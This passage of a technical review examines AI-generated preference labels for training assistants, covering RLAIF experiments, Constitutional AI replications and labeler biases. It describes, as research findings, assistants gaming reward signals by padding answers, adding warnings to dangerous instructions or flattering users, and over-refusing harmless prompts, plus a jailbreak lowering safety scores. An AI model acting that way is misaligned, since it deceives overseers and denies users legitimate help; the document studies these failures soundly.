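|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Human labels against starting model | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
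| AI labels against human labels | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, averaging over 160 characters compared with 132, so the length correction matters. Lee and colleagues estimated how often each model would have won if the two summaries had been equally long. The correction removed much of the apparent improvement, and did so equally for the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels.

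Evasiveness is less likely to explain the result here than in Anthropic's test. Lee and colleagues used Anthropic's old human labels, which favored refusals, but their evaluators only decided whether a response was harmful, so a flat refusal counted as harmless. If anything, this should have helped the assistant trained on human labels, yet it did worse. The more likely cause is noise in the crowdworkers' labels, because inconsistent labels train a reward model to give safe and harmful answers closer scores. A labeler that applies one standard consistently can therefore produce a safer assistant, even if its standard is no better than the crowdworkers'.

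The reward models' accuracies fit this explanation. The model trained on AI labels was slightly worse than the one trained on human labels at predicting the human choices in Anthropic's data, but it produced the more harmless assistant. Evidently, matching those choices more closely did not necessarily make the assistant more harmless.

The harmless rate doesn't measure whether an assistant explains its objections, so an assistant that refused every request would score close to 100 percent. Lee and colleagues don't report how helpful their harmless assistants were. The labeler's instructions also didn't discourage evasion. In one of the two worked examples, the less harmful reply to a question about embezzling money is "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" The 88 percent of responses rated harmless could therefore include many evasive answers, which Anthropic wanted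 to eliminate.

Lee and colleagues changed the form of the labels as well as their source. The AI labels were probabilities averaged over both orders of the responses, while the human labels were plain choices. Rounding the AI labels to 0 or 1 would have shown whether this difference mattered. They also trained only one assistant of each kind for the harmlessness comparison, so their significance test covers variation in the responses but not variation between training runs.

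Lee and colleagues gave their harmlessness labeler one general instruction, to choose the more harmful response, and two examples, so their experiment also doesn't test a constitution. They presumably reversed the labeler's choices to train the reward model, as Anthropic had done with its human red-team data. The result supports using a language model as a labeler, but it has little bearing on whether 16 principles work better than one instruction.

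### How much does the labeler's size matter?

Lee and colleagues tested whether the large labeler had passed on abilities that the small assistant lacked. They labeled summaries with an extra-small PaLM 2, the same size as the model they were training. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the version trained with the large labeler, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is surprising, because the small labeler agreed with people far less often than the large one did.

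*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that models trained on feedback from OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, did about as well as models trained on human feedback, and sometimes better. The trained models were 10 to 100 times the size of OPT-125M. In some instances, OPT-125M's feedback worked better than GPT-4's.

These results may mean that training only needs labels that are right somewhat more often than wrong, because averaging over thousands of pairs removes many of the mistakes. The evaluations may also be too insensitive to show the benefit of better labels. Either explanation makes "as good as human labels" less impressive than it sounds. If a model with 125 million parameters can match the human labels, doing so doesn't require much understanding of harm.

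Neither result establishes how large a labeler must be to judge harmlessness. Lee and colleagues tested the same-size labeler only on summaries. A good summary mostly repeats what is in the post, so judging one takes less knowledge than recognizing a subtly dangerous answer.

### Scoring responses during training

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model altogether. In this variant, called direct RLAIF, the labeler rates each response as the assistant writes it, and the rating becomes the reward. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. Rather than take the single most likely number, the researchers computed a weighted average:

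score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

Here P(7), for example, is the labeler's probability of answering "7", normalized so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. If the labeler gives 20 percent to a 6, 50 percent to a 7 and 30 percent to an 8, the score is 7.1. Another response might also have 7 as its most likely rating but score 6.8, so the weighted score distinguishes two responses that the most likely rating would treat as equal. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the score to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes about 0.36.

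This avoids a stale reward model, because the labeler never trains on the assistant's early responses. It also saves the work of labeling pairs and training a separate model.

On summaries, evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the version with a reward model 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after correcting for length. Both versions used the extra-small labeler, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward's source fairly well. Direct RLAIF beat the starting model 74 percent of the time, and the version with a reward model beat it 68 percent of the time. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the starting model 66 percent of the time with an exact copy of that model as the labeler, so the model improved by training on its own ratings.

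Lee and colleagues suggest two causes for the advantage: the reward never goes stale, and no judgment is lost in training a second model to imitate the first. The experiment can't separate these causes. A useful third condition would be to retrain the reward model on fresh responses throughout training, since that would address only staleness.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" didn't test direct scoring on harmlessness, where it may work less well. The paper's evaluators found many responses equally safe, so the labeler might give almost every decent refusal the same high rating. Comparing two refusals side by side may reveal a difference in tone that separate ratings miss. Direct scoring also has no obvious place for Anthropic's human helpfulness labels, which the hybrid preference model learns from, so a developer would need to add a second source of reward for them.

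Another drawback of direct scoring is that it runs the labeler on every response during training, which takes a lot of compute if the labeler is large. Direct scoring avoids staleness, but the labeler's ratings are still imperfect, and an assistant trained on them for long enough could learn which stock phrases earn a 10.

### Would copying good answers work as well?

All these experiments compare one kind of preference label with another. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether AI preference labels are worth using when a strong model could instead write good answers for the student model to imitate.

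Many open models at the time were trained first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this by training each base model to imitate GPT-3.5 on 10 percent of their prompts, then using GPT-4's preferences on the other 90 percent. Most models improved substantially over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But training the same base models only to imitate GPT-4's answers worked as well or better every time. Adding GPT-4's preferences after that brought no significant further gain.

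"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" concludes that preference labels had mostly compensated for a weak teacher, the model that wrote the example answers. Training on AI feedback clearly beat imitating those answers only when the base model was strong and the labeler was considerably more capable than the teacher. The paper also notes that a comparison can cost more than an example answer, because the labeler has to read two responses before choosing.

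Google's harmlessness experiment did not control for access to a larger model. Lee and colleagues could have had the large PaLM 2 answer the red-team prompts and trained the small model to imitate those answers. If that had also produced 88 percent harmless responses, the benefit would have come from access to the larger model and not from the preference labels themselves.

Sharma and colleagues' argument applies less well to Constitutional AI. The helpful RLHF model wrote the revised answers for the supervised stage, and the feedback model was either a pretrained model or that same helpful RLHF model. The feedback model therefore had no obvious advantage in capability over the model that wrote the answers, so by their account the reinforcement learning stage should have added little. But RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI.

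The difference may come from the training method. Sharma and colleagues used direct preference optimization on a fixed set of pairs, whereas Anthropic's assistant kept writing new responses and getting scores for them. The teacher's answers were also flawed, because SL-CAI was trained on all four rounds of revision, including first revisions that still contained some harm. A model may recognize such flaws more reliably than it avoids them.

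Sharma and colleagues tested how well models follow instructions, not how safely they respond. GPT-4 or Claude served as both labeler and final judge, which should have favored the models trained on preferences and so makes the negative result more convincing. The researchers caution against extending the result to human feedback, because people find it much easier to choose between answers than to write good ones.

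### Open replications

Anthropic did its main experiments on a 52-billion-parameter model that outsiders couldn't use. Other researchers have since tried the method on open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and had some success at reducing harm. Most of these projects changed the labeling stage, so their results are better evidence about self-revision than about AI-labeled comparisons.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) came closest to the original method, using Meta's Llama 3-8B. After a supervised stage with about 10,000 revised answers, the model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between them according to one of Anthropic's principles. Zhang discarded the 3 percent of pairs on which GPT-4o reached no decision and trained the model on 5,000 of the others with direct preference optimization. The labels recorded only which response GPT-4o chose,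 and Zhang did not use a preference model.

Attacks from a set of harmful prompts succeeded 71 percent of the time against the original model and 42 percent against the final one. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored from 1 to 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. It fell by a full point on follow-up questions and by 0.2 on opening questions. Zhang doesn't give separate results for the supervised stage, so it isn't clear how much of either change came from the AI labels.

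The final model also ended some answers by repeating the same friendly goodbye again and again. Zhang traced this to the supervised stage, where many of the revised answers contained strings of emojis. If Zhang is right, the AI labels did not cause the repetition, although they evidently didn't correct it. Zhang suggests that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but an experiment with one model size can't establish that.

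One of Zhang's examples shows how a label can go wrong. A user asks about successful bank robbers. The first response declines with the poor excuse that answering "would require an immense amount of research". The second explains that bank robbery is a serious crime and that past successes are nothing to celebrate. The principle covered toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, which neither response contained, and GPT-4o chose the first response, the kind of evasive answer that Constitutional AI was supposed to discourage. A single example can't show how often this happens.

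Zhang's undated follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used a second model to remove emojis and repeated sentences before each training stage. Training then ran smoothly, but Zhang reports only measurements taken during training, and smooth training doesn't guarantee that the finished model stopped repeating itself or stayed safe.

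Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) paired Mistral 7B's first answer to each harmful prompt with its revised answer, and assumed the revision was better instead of having a feedback model compare the two. The forum post *Contextual Constitutional AI* borrowed this approach. It takes little compute, but it produces wrong labels whenever a revision fails to remove the harm. It also trains the model mainly to tell bad answers from decent ones rather than to choose between two decent ones.

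Hugging Face's model avoided undesirable answers to all 10 test prompts, while a similar model trained without the constitutional data avoided them on 5. When the team added a well-known jailbreak, a text designed to bypass a model's restrictions, the scores fell to 5 and 1 respectively. The team found no significant loss of helpfulness. Ten prompts give only a rough impression, but the version trained only to imitate the revised answers got exactly the same safety scores as the one also trained on preference pairs, much as Sharma and colleagues would have predicted.

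Results also vary with the base model. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Menke and Tan tested self-critique on four small models whose safety training had been removed. The Llama-based models became much less harmful, while the others had trouble recognizing harm. A small model that can't recognize harm in its own answers would probably make a poor feedback model too, which may be why Zhang used GPT-4o for the labeling.

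Results from Zhang and Hugging Face suggest that self-revision, with or without AI labels, can make a small open model safer. Neither trained a matching model on human harmlessness labels, so their results can't show whether human labels would have worked better.

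## Systematic errors in AI labels

Training on thousands of comparisons averages out a labeler's random errors but not its systematic ones. Suppose each pair in a set contains a mild refusal and a stern one that are equally harmless, so each should win half the time. If the labeler picks at random, the stern refusal's win rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 pairs and half a point after 10,000. If the labeler has a slight bias toward sternness and picks the stern refusal 60 percent of the time, the win rate will still be off by about 10 points after a million pairs. The preference model then learns to score stern refusals higher, and reinforcement learning makes the assistant sterner.

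### Human noise and AI bias

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, use this distinction to explain why AI labels carry a special risk. In their model, each labeler perceives the true quality of a response plus an error:

human rating = true quality + random noise

AI rating = true quality + bias(response)

Random noise in the ratings averages zero, so its effect on an average of N ratings shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Bias depends on the response itself, so averaging doesn't remove it. If an AI labeler favors confident or agreeable answers, it consistently rates them higher than they deserve. Training can't separate this inflation from real quality, so the assistant may learn to get higher ratings by, for example, endorsing a user's conspiracy theory.

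The model is too favorable to human labels. The crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers was a bias in the sense of the second equation, and collecting ten times as many labels under the same instructions would have reproduced it. People also share a preference for longer answers. Lee and colleagues read summaries from their two trained models and found that the one trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, where the one trained on AI labels did not. The summaries from the model trained on AI labels were sometimes less fluent. These patterns may not hold up, since a blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference, but they are what one would expect if human and AI labelers overlook different faults.

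Human workers and feedback models both make random and systematic errors. Some of a worker's errors come from personal taste or tiredness and partly cancel out across a large workforce, while others come from the instructions and affect every worker. A feedback model also makes random errors, for instance when it samples its reasoning. But one feedback model labels the entire dataset, so no other labeler can offset its biases.

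Random errors also do harm. If the better response should win 90 percent of the time and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, it wins only 70 percent, and the score gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 0.85. The better response still scores higher, but it might not with systematic errors.

Systematic errors are also harder to detect. Anthropic's April 2022 test compared preference models trained on separate halves of the data, which reveals when an assistant exploits random errors in one half. But if both halves contain the same labeler bias, both preference models learn it, and their scores can still agree while the assistant exploits it.

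Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may amplify the labeler's biases. They would keep human experts trained to follow strict policies as the standard for labeling in medicine, law and employment.

### The order of the options

A feedback model may favor a response because it comes first or second in the question. Lee and colleagues tested labelers of three sizes for this bias by swapping the order of each pair of summaries.

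| Labeler | Chose the same position both times | Position favored in those cases | Highest possible accuracy with one random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 large | 18% | first, 94% of the time | 91% |
| PaLM 2 small | 21% | second, 91% of the time | 89.5% |
| PaLM 2 extra-small | 56% | second, 99% of the time | 72% |

The last column follows from the first. When a labeler picks the same position in both orders, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets half of those pairs right on average. Even if the extra-small model judged every other pair correctly, it couldn't exceed 72 percent accuracy.

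If a labeler picked the same position after the responses were swapped only because it was inconsistent, those picks would split about evenly between first and second. Nearly all of each model's repeated picks favor one position, which is good evidence of a real bias. The large model favors the opposite position from the two smaller ones, so a developer has to measure the bias in a particular labeler before correcting for it. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on position because they are better at judging the content.

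To see what the bias does to a soft label, let t be the log-odds that the feedback model would give response A on content alone, and b the extra log-odds it gives to whichever response comes first. The probability of A is then

A listed first: sigmoid(t + b)

A listed second: sigmoid(t − b)

If A is slightly better, with t = 0.4, and the bias is b = 1, the label for A is 0.80 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, so the labeler prefers the worse response in the second order. The average of the two labels is 0.58, which favors A and is close to the 0.60 that an unbiased labeler would give.

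In this model, averaging always restores the right direction of the preference. If t is positive, sigmoid(t + b) is larger than sigmoid(b − t), which equals 1 − sigmoid(t − b). Therefore sigmoid(t + b) and sigmoid(t − b) add up to more than 1, and their average is above one half. Averaging does not always restore the strength of the preference, as the table shows for t = 0.4.

| Bias b | A first | A second | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds, as a probability |
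|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.010 | 0.503 | 0.60 |

When the bias is very strong, the average probability barely favors A. Averaging the log-odds removes the bias completely, but only if the bias adds the same amount to every pair's log-odds. This assumption needs to be checked.

The order of clamping and averaging can change the final label. Suppose two probabilities for A are 0.80 and 0.35. Clamping them to the range 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which average to 0.5, so the preference for A disappears. Averaging first gives about 0.58, which is already within the range, so the preference remains. Rounding to hard labels before averaging also removes the preference, because 1 and 0 average to 0.5.

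Under this model, a labeler chooses the same position twice whenever b is larger than the size of t, so the bias affects pairs of similar quality most. Lee and colleagues measured the bias on summaries for which a person had expressed a strong preference. Two polite refusals from the SL-CAI model are probably much closer in quality, so the same labeler would likely choose the same position twice more often on Constitutional AI's pairs.

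### Why random ordering is nearly enough

The main text of *Constitutional AI* gives the question template and describes the random choice of principle, but does not mention swapping the order of the two responses. Li et al. and Lee et al. averaged over both orders.

The omission probably did less damage than it might seem to. A preference model scores one response at a time and has no information about the response's position in the labeler's question. Position can affect its scores only if it correlates with something the model can detect in the text. If the order is random, the bias is as likely to help a response as to hurt it. In the example, half of the similar pairs get a label of 0.80 and half get 0.35, and training on them has the same average gradient as training on 0.58. The bias becomes noise of about 0.22 per label, which averages down to about 0.02 over 100 similar pairs.

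Constitutional AI may get this protection without shuffling. The SL-CAI model writes both responses to the same prompt, so unless the researchers sorted them, neither the first nor the second should be better, longer or milder on average.

The order could cause a systematic error if the pairs came from a different source. Suppose a developer compares each original answer with its revision and always lists the revision second. A labeler that favors the first option would then be biased against every revision, and the preference model would learn to give lower scores to whatever revisions have in common, such as an explanation of the objection. Shuffling the order prevents this without adding questions. Asking about each pair in both orders also removes the noise, but it doubles the number of questions, which for Anthropic's comparisons would have meant 365,662 instead of 182,831.

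Repeating a question with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites a study by Norman, Rivera and Hughes in which two judges in commercial use had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but still had a severe position bias.

### Longer answers and familiar styles

Swapping the order of the responses has no effect on a bias toward longer answers, because length is a property of the response. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. One refusal is a clear sentence, and the other adds a paragraph of reassurance. If the content favors the short refusal by 0.4 in log-odds and the labeler's length bias favors the long one by 0.6, the short refusal gets a label of 0.45 in either order. With more pairs of this kind, the preference model only learns more reliably that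 the long refusal is better. The assistant can then raise its score by writing more, which is much easier than finding a better answer.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) name position, length, formatting and the model that wrote an answer as features that bias AI judges without changing the answer's meaning. They trained a judge to resist these biases by altering one feature at a time and teaching it to prefer the verdict unaffected by the change. Without this training stage, the judge's agreement with human annotations fell from 76.8 to 75.7 percent on one test, and its agreement with reference verdicts on their own benchmark from 71.5 to 68.2 percent.

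Those differences are modest and combine several biases, so they don't show how much length alone matters. Agreement with human annotations may also understate the problem. If people and AI judges both favor long answers, a judge that stops doing so can become fairer but agree less with people.

Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored detailed answers, which suggests a length bias but doesn't measure it precisely. Bai and colleagues don't compare the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in their main text, so the size of any length bias in the original harmlessness labels is unknown.

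A developer could estimate the effect of length with the correction that Lee and colleagues applied to their human evaluations, a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two answers' lengths. They called this imperfect because it relies on the regression capturing the relationship correctly, and thought it would be more principled to train the assistants to write answers of similar length.

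Anthropic wanted the model to explain its objection when it refused, which takes more words than "I can't answer that". Removing every association between length and harmlessness labels would therefore also remove part of what the labels were supposed to teach. A better test for length bias is to pad a response with sentences that add nothing and check whether its label improves.

A labeler may also favor text that resembles its own. In Constitutional AI, the SL-CAI model writes both responses, so this bias can't favor one model's answers over another's. It could still favor the response phrased more like the feedback model's own output, which would make the assistant's style more uniform over many rounds of training.

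A labeler's preference for its own style is more likely to skew the labels when the paired responses come from several models. For each prompt, Li and colleagues collected nine responses: one from the model they were training, four from similar models, and four from other models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which then powered the basic version of ChatGPT, judged them all. Any preference for its own style would have pushed the trained model toward writing like ChatGPT. They reported label accuracy by type of prompt but not by the model that wrote the response, a breakdown that would have shown such a preference.

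### Errors that all the principles share

Drawing one of 16 principles at random helps average out errors caused by a particular wording. Suppose the feedback model's log-odds for a response have three parts: what the principle implies, a quirk caused by its wording, and a bias the model has under any wording. If the quirks are typically 0.8 in size and unrelated, their average over 16 principles is typically 0.8/√16 = 0.2 in size. A shared bias of 0.5 remains 0.5 after averaging.

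More data doesn't remove the remaining 0.2 either, because the same 16 wordings produce all the labels, so reducing it requires new principles. To reduce the shared bias, developers have to change the labeler, for example by using several feedback models, correcting the labels against a sample of careful human judgments, or writing a principle that directly opposes the bias. Bai and colleagues used the last method when they rewrote principles to discourage accusatory responses, but it works only for biases that somebody has noticed.

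Several feedback models are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Models trained on similar text, or on one another's answers, may well share a preference for longer or more reassuring responses, and their agreement would then look like confirmation that the labels are correct.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A labeler that does well on a test can fail on other material. According to Lyu and Rahmani, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models that judge harmfulness can perform close to chance when red-teaming changes their inputs.

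If an AI labeler with accuracy near 50 percent is guessing, its errors cancel out, and the preference model learns almost nothing from those pairs. But if the labeler follows a fixed rule that happens to be right half the time, such as treating any answer with a warning as safe, the preference model learns the rule. The assistant could then earn a higher score by adding warnings to dangerous instructions. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer has to look at what the wrong labels have in common.

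Constitutional AI is vulnerable to this problem because its harmlessness prompts come from red teaming, while the feedback model's calibration check used hand-written test pairs. Retraining the preference model on fresh AI labels, which Bai and colleagues hoped to automate, wouldn't help if the feedback model judged the new responses badly.

### Labels that can be checked step by step

Systematic errors are easier to find if a reviewer can see how each label was produced. Lyu and Rahmani object that an AI judge returns a verdict, perhaps with a rationale, but doesn't record the smaller decisions behind it, such as whether a request is for practical steps. A reviewer who doubts the verdict can only run the judge again, and a second verdict doesn't show which decision produced the first.

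Their alternative, called symbolic preference labeling, lets a language model describe the prompt and the responses but leaves the choice between them to fixed rules:

1. Llama-3.3-70B assigns each prompt one of ten topics and answers five yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it asks for a specific method or has a fictional setting. Both responses share these answers.
2. The same model answers four yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it is mainly a refusal and whether it provides useful content.
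3. Eight handwritten rules turn the answers into a verdict on each response. From best to worst, the possible verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.
4. The response with the better verdict wins. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

In one recorded example, a user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers, and one response discusses them while the other declines. The model marked the topic as harmless, the first response as useful and the second as a refusal, so the rules produced "helpful compliance" and "unjustified refusal". Anyone who disagrees with the label can point to the model's answer or the rule that seems wrong.

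The method also avoids bias toward the response shown first or second, because the model describes each response separately. Lyu and Rahmani used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts. No rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of answers. Of the 481 pairs selected for the experiment, 465 received a label. The team could reproduce all of these labels from the stored answers without rerunning the language model.

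But Lyu and Rahmani stress that the records don't prove the answers are correct. For 200 prompts, they compared the model's answers with the most common answer among six people. The model agreed with people 76 percent of the time on whether a prompt asks for practical steps, and all 43 of its errors were false positives. So were 36 of its 37 errors on whether a prompt has an educational purpose.

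Both errors are systematic, and their effects can be worked out from the rules. Wrongly detecting a request for steps can make a question about a sensitive topic count as a request for instructions, so the rules treat refusing as justified and answering as harmful. Wrongly detecting an educational purpose can create a label that favors answering where the rules would otherwise have given no verdict. A conventional judge could make the same two mistakes, but its verdicts alone wouldn't show which one it had made.

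Missing answers were also concentrated in prompts about self-harm. For eight of the 200 prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of the requested answers. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm. The failure rate was therefore 4 percent overall but 36 percent in this group, where good labels matter a great deal. Nobody checked the four answers about each *response* against human judgments.

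Lyu and Rahmani also asked Llama-3.3-70B to judge the pairs directly, using the rules in plain English. The direct judge had a preference on 443 pairs and disagreed with the symbolic label on 93 of them, or 21 percent. The same model made both sets of judgments, so the disagreement came from the procedure, but it doesn't establish which labels were right.

Lyu and Rahmani then trained Google's Gemma-4-12B on each set of labels, with five runs per set. On 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the models trained on symbolic labels refused 40.5 percent of the time, and those trained on the direct judge's labels refused 45.6 percent. Both groups refused about 85 percent of 655 toxic prompts. The lower refusal rate on harmless prompts may not be an improvement, because the pairs had been selected using the symbolic method, and a text-matching program counted refusals without assessing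 whether the other answers were useful. Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory, and they haven't tested whether the records help human reviewers find more mistakes.

The rules are too coarse for many of the comparisons in Constitutional AI. If someone asks how to shoplift, a kind refusal and a scolding one both count as justified refusals, so the pair gets no label. Of the 465 labeled pairs, 463 compare an answer with a refusal. The method could audit the labels on pairs like these, but a developer would still need a feedback model or a person to choose between two refusals.
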